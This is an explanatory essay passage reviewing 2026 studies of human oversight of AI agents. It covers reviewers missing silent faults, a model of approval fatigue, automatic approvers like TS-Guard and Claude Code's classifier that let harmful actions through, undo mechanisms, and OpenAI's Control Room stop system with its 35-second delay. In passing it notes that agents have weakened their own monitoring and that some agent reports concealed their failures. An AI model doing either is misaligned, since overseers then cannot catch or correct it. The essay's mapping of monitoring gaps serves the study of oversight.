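Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and the six beginners 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people caught errors, which counts somewhat against Anthropic's hopeful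 reading.

People may pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each, varying what people saw when reviewing a web-browsing agent's work. In the first study, people could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Even so, 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets ended with a wrong answer.

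For the last study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (an effect size of 0.65, where 0.5 is medium), but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 on the same scale, which the researchers didn't consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people, but a clearer display can evidently make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate.

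Neither experiment compared approving every step with watching and stepping in. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, addresses part of that question with a simulation. A reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity C and then tires, so that the chance of catching one at the nth review is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. With a capacity of 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 actions in the test set, and 22% got through when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 72%. As Turan says, these results follow from assuming that reviewers tire, and no one has yet fitted the fatigue curve to data from real people. The results show that more approval requests could make an agent less safe, but not how many requests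 it would take.

### Better gates and an undo button

Approval requests can fail for simpler reasons than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, someone who approves a short command to run a setup script also approves whatever is in the script.

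Approving a plan in advance takes less effort, but *Waypoint* (2026) warns that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. Engineers accepted 82% of plans in one system that required their approval, which could mean the plans were good or that the engineers barely read them.

Another solution is to reserve human oversight for the actions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. To reduce the time lost to waiting, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the agent can carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the action on hold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made after an irreversible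 action "notification rather than control", so the agent has to ask before it acts.

Software can also approve an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action for signs of danger before it runs. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. Other automatic approvers have done far worse. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an approver called TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks, but stopped the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It was at least as likely to block the harmless versions of those tasks as the dangerous ones.

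The same work tested a file system that let the agent undo its own changes without an approver. The agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the other 36. Some of that gap must reflect whether the agent noticed the problem. But an undo function helps even when an approver has missed the danger, as long as a person or a system detects it while the damage is still reversible.

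### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has kept a stronger form of control over the models it is still developing. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across OpenAI's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, explains the steps. A separate monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alarm or pause the job itself. Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the computers refuse its next request to generate anything. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

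If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again. A loss of contact therefore stops the machine, whereas at level 6 of the ten-level scale it goes ahead unless a person objects. This safeguard matters because agents have at times weakened their own monitoring.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring model decides to stop the job. An agent that takes one action a second would take 35 more actions before stopping, or 635 if a person first spent ten minutes working out whether the alarm was real. Letting the monitoring model pause jobs avoids most of that wait, but then a machine makes the urgent decision and people review it afterwards. The system also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI therefore also limits what agents can reach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from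 November 2026, lists sealed-off environments among the company's safeguards during research.

Control Room combines high machine autonomy with a real human ability to stop the machines, though that ability is as blunt as being able to halt a fleet of driverless taxis.

### Agents that outpace their supervisors

A person can't check every action of a fast agent. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, the person can check 180, or 30%. But Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions in its customer data appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent would take about five irreversible actions an hour, which a person could check in under two minutes. A reviewer working full time could cover 37 such agents, though the job would then be as tiring as Turan's model assumes.

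Oversight depends heavily on the software sorting actions correctly, because a person never sees an irreversible action that it has labelled harmless. The share may also rise as companies give agents riskier work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that with a large enough fleet, even selective checking fails, and supervisors must decide which agents deserve attention.

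Agents can help by asking for human attention, though an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is roughly what the interdependence school would want, though Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

An agent's superior skill is a more serious problem for human control than its speed. Feng and colleagues accept that involving users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced, for instance by running a program to see whether it does what they wanted. But in law,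 medicine or finance, checking the work may take nearly as much expertise as doing it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents. They recommend deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors and practice at the underlying work. They base their case on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and don't test the remedies on agents.

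People can keep some kinds of control over an agent without being more skilled than it is. A company's owner can decide whether to sue without being a better lawyer than the one they hire. Similarly, a person can choose an agent's goals, restrict what it can access and shut it down, however fast or clever it is. High automation is therefore compatible with high human control over these decisions.

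But the owner has to find out whether the lawyer did the job properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point to agents whose reports concealed their failures. Most people in Dissanayake's experiment who missed a fault were confident there wasn't one.
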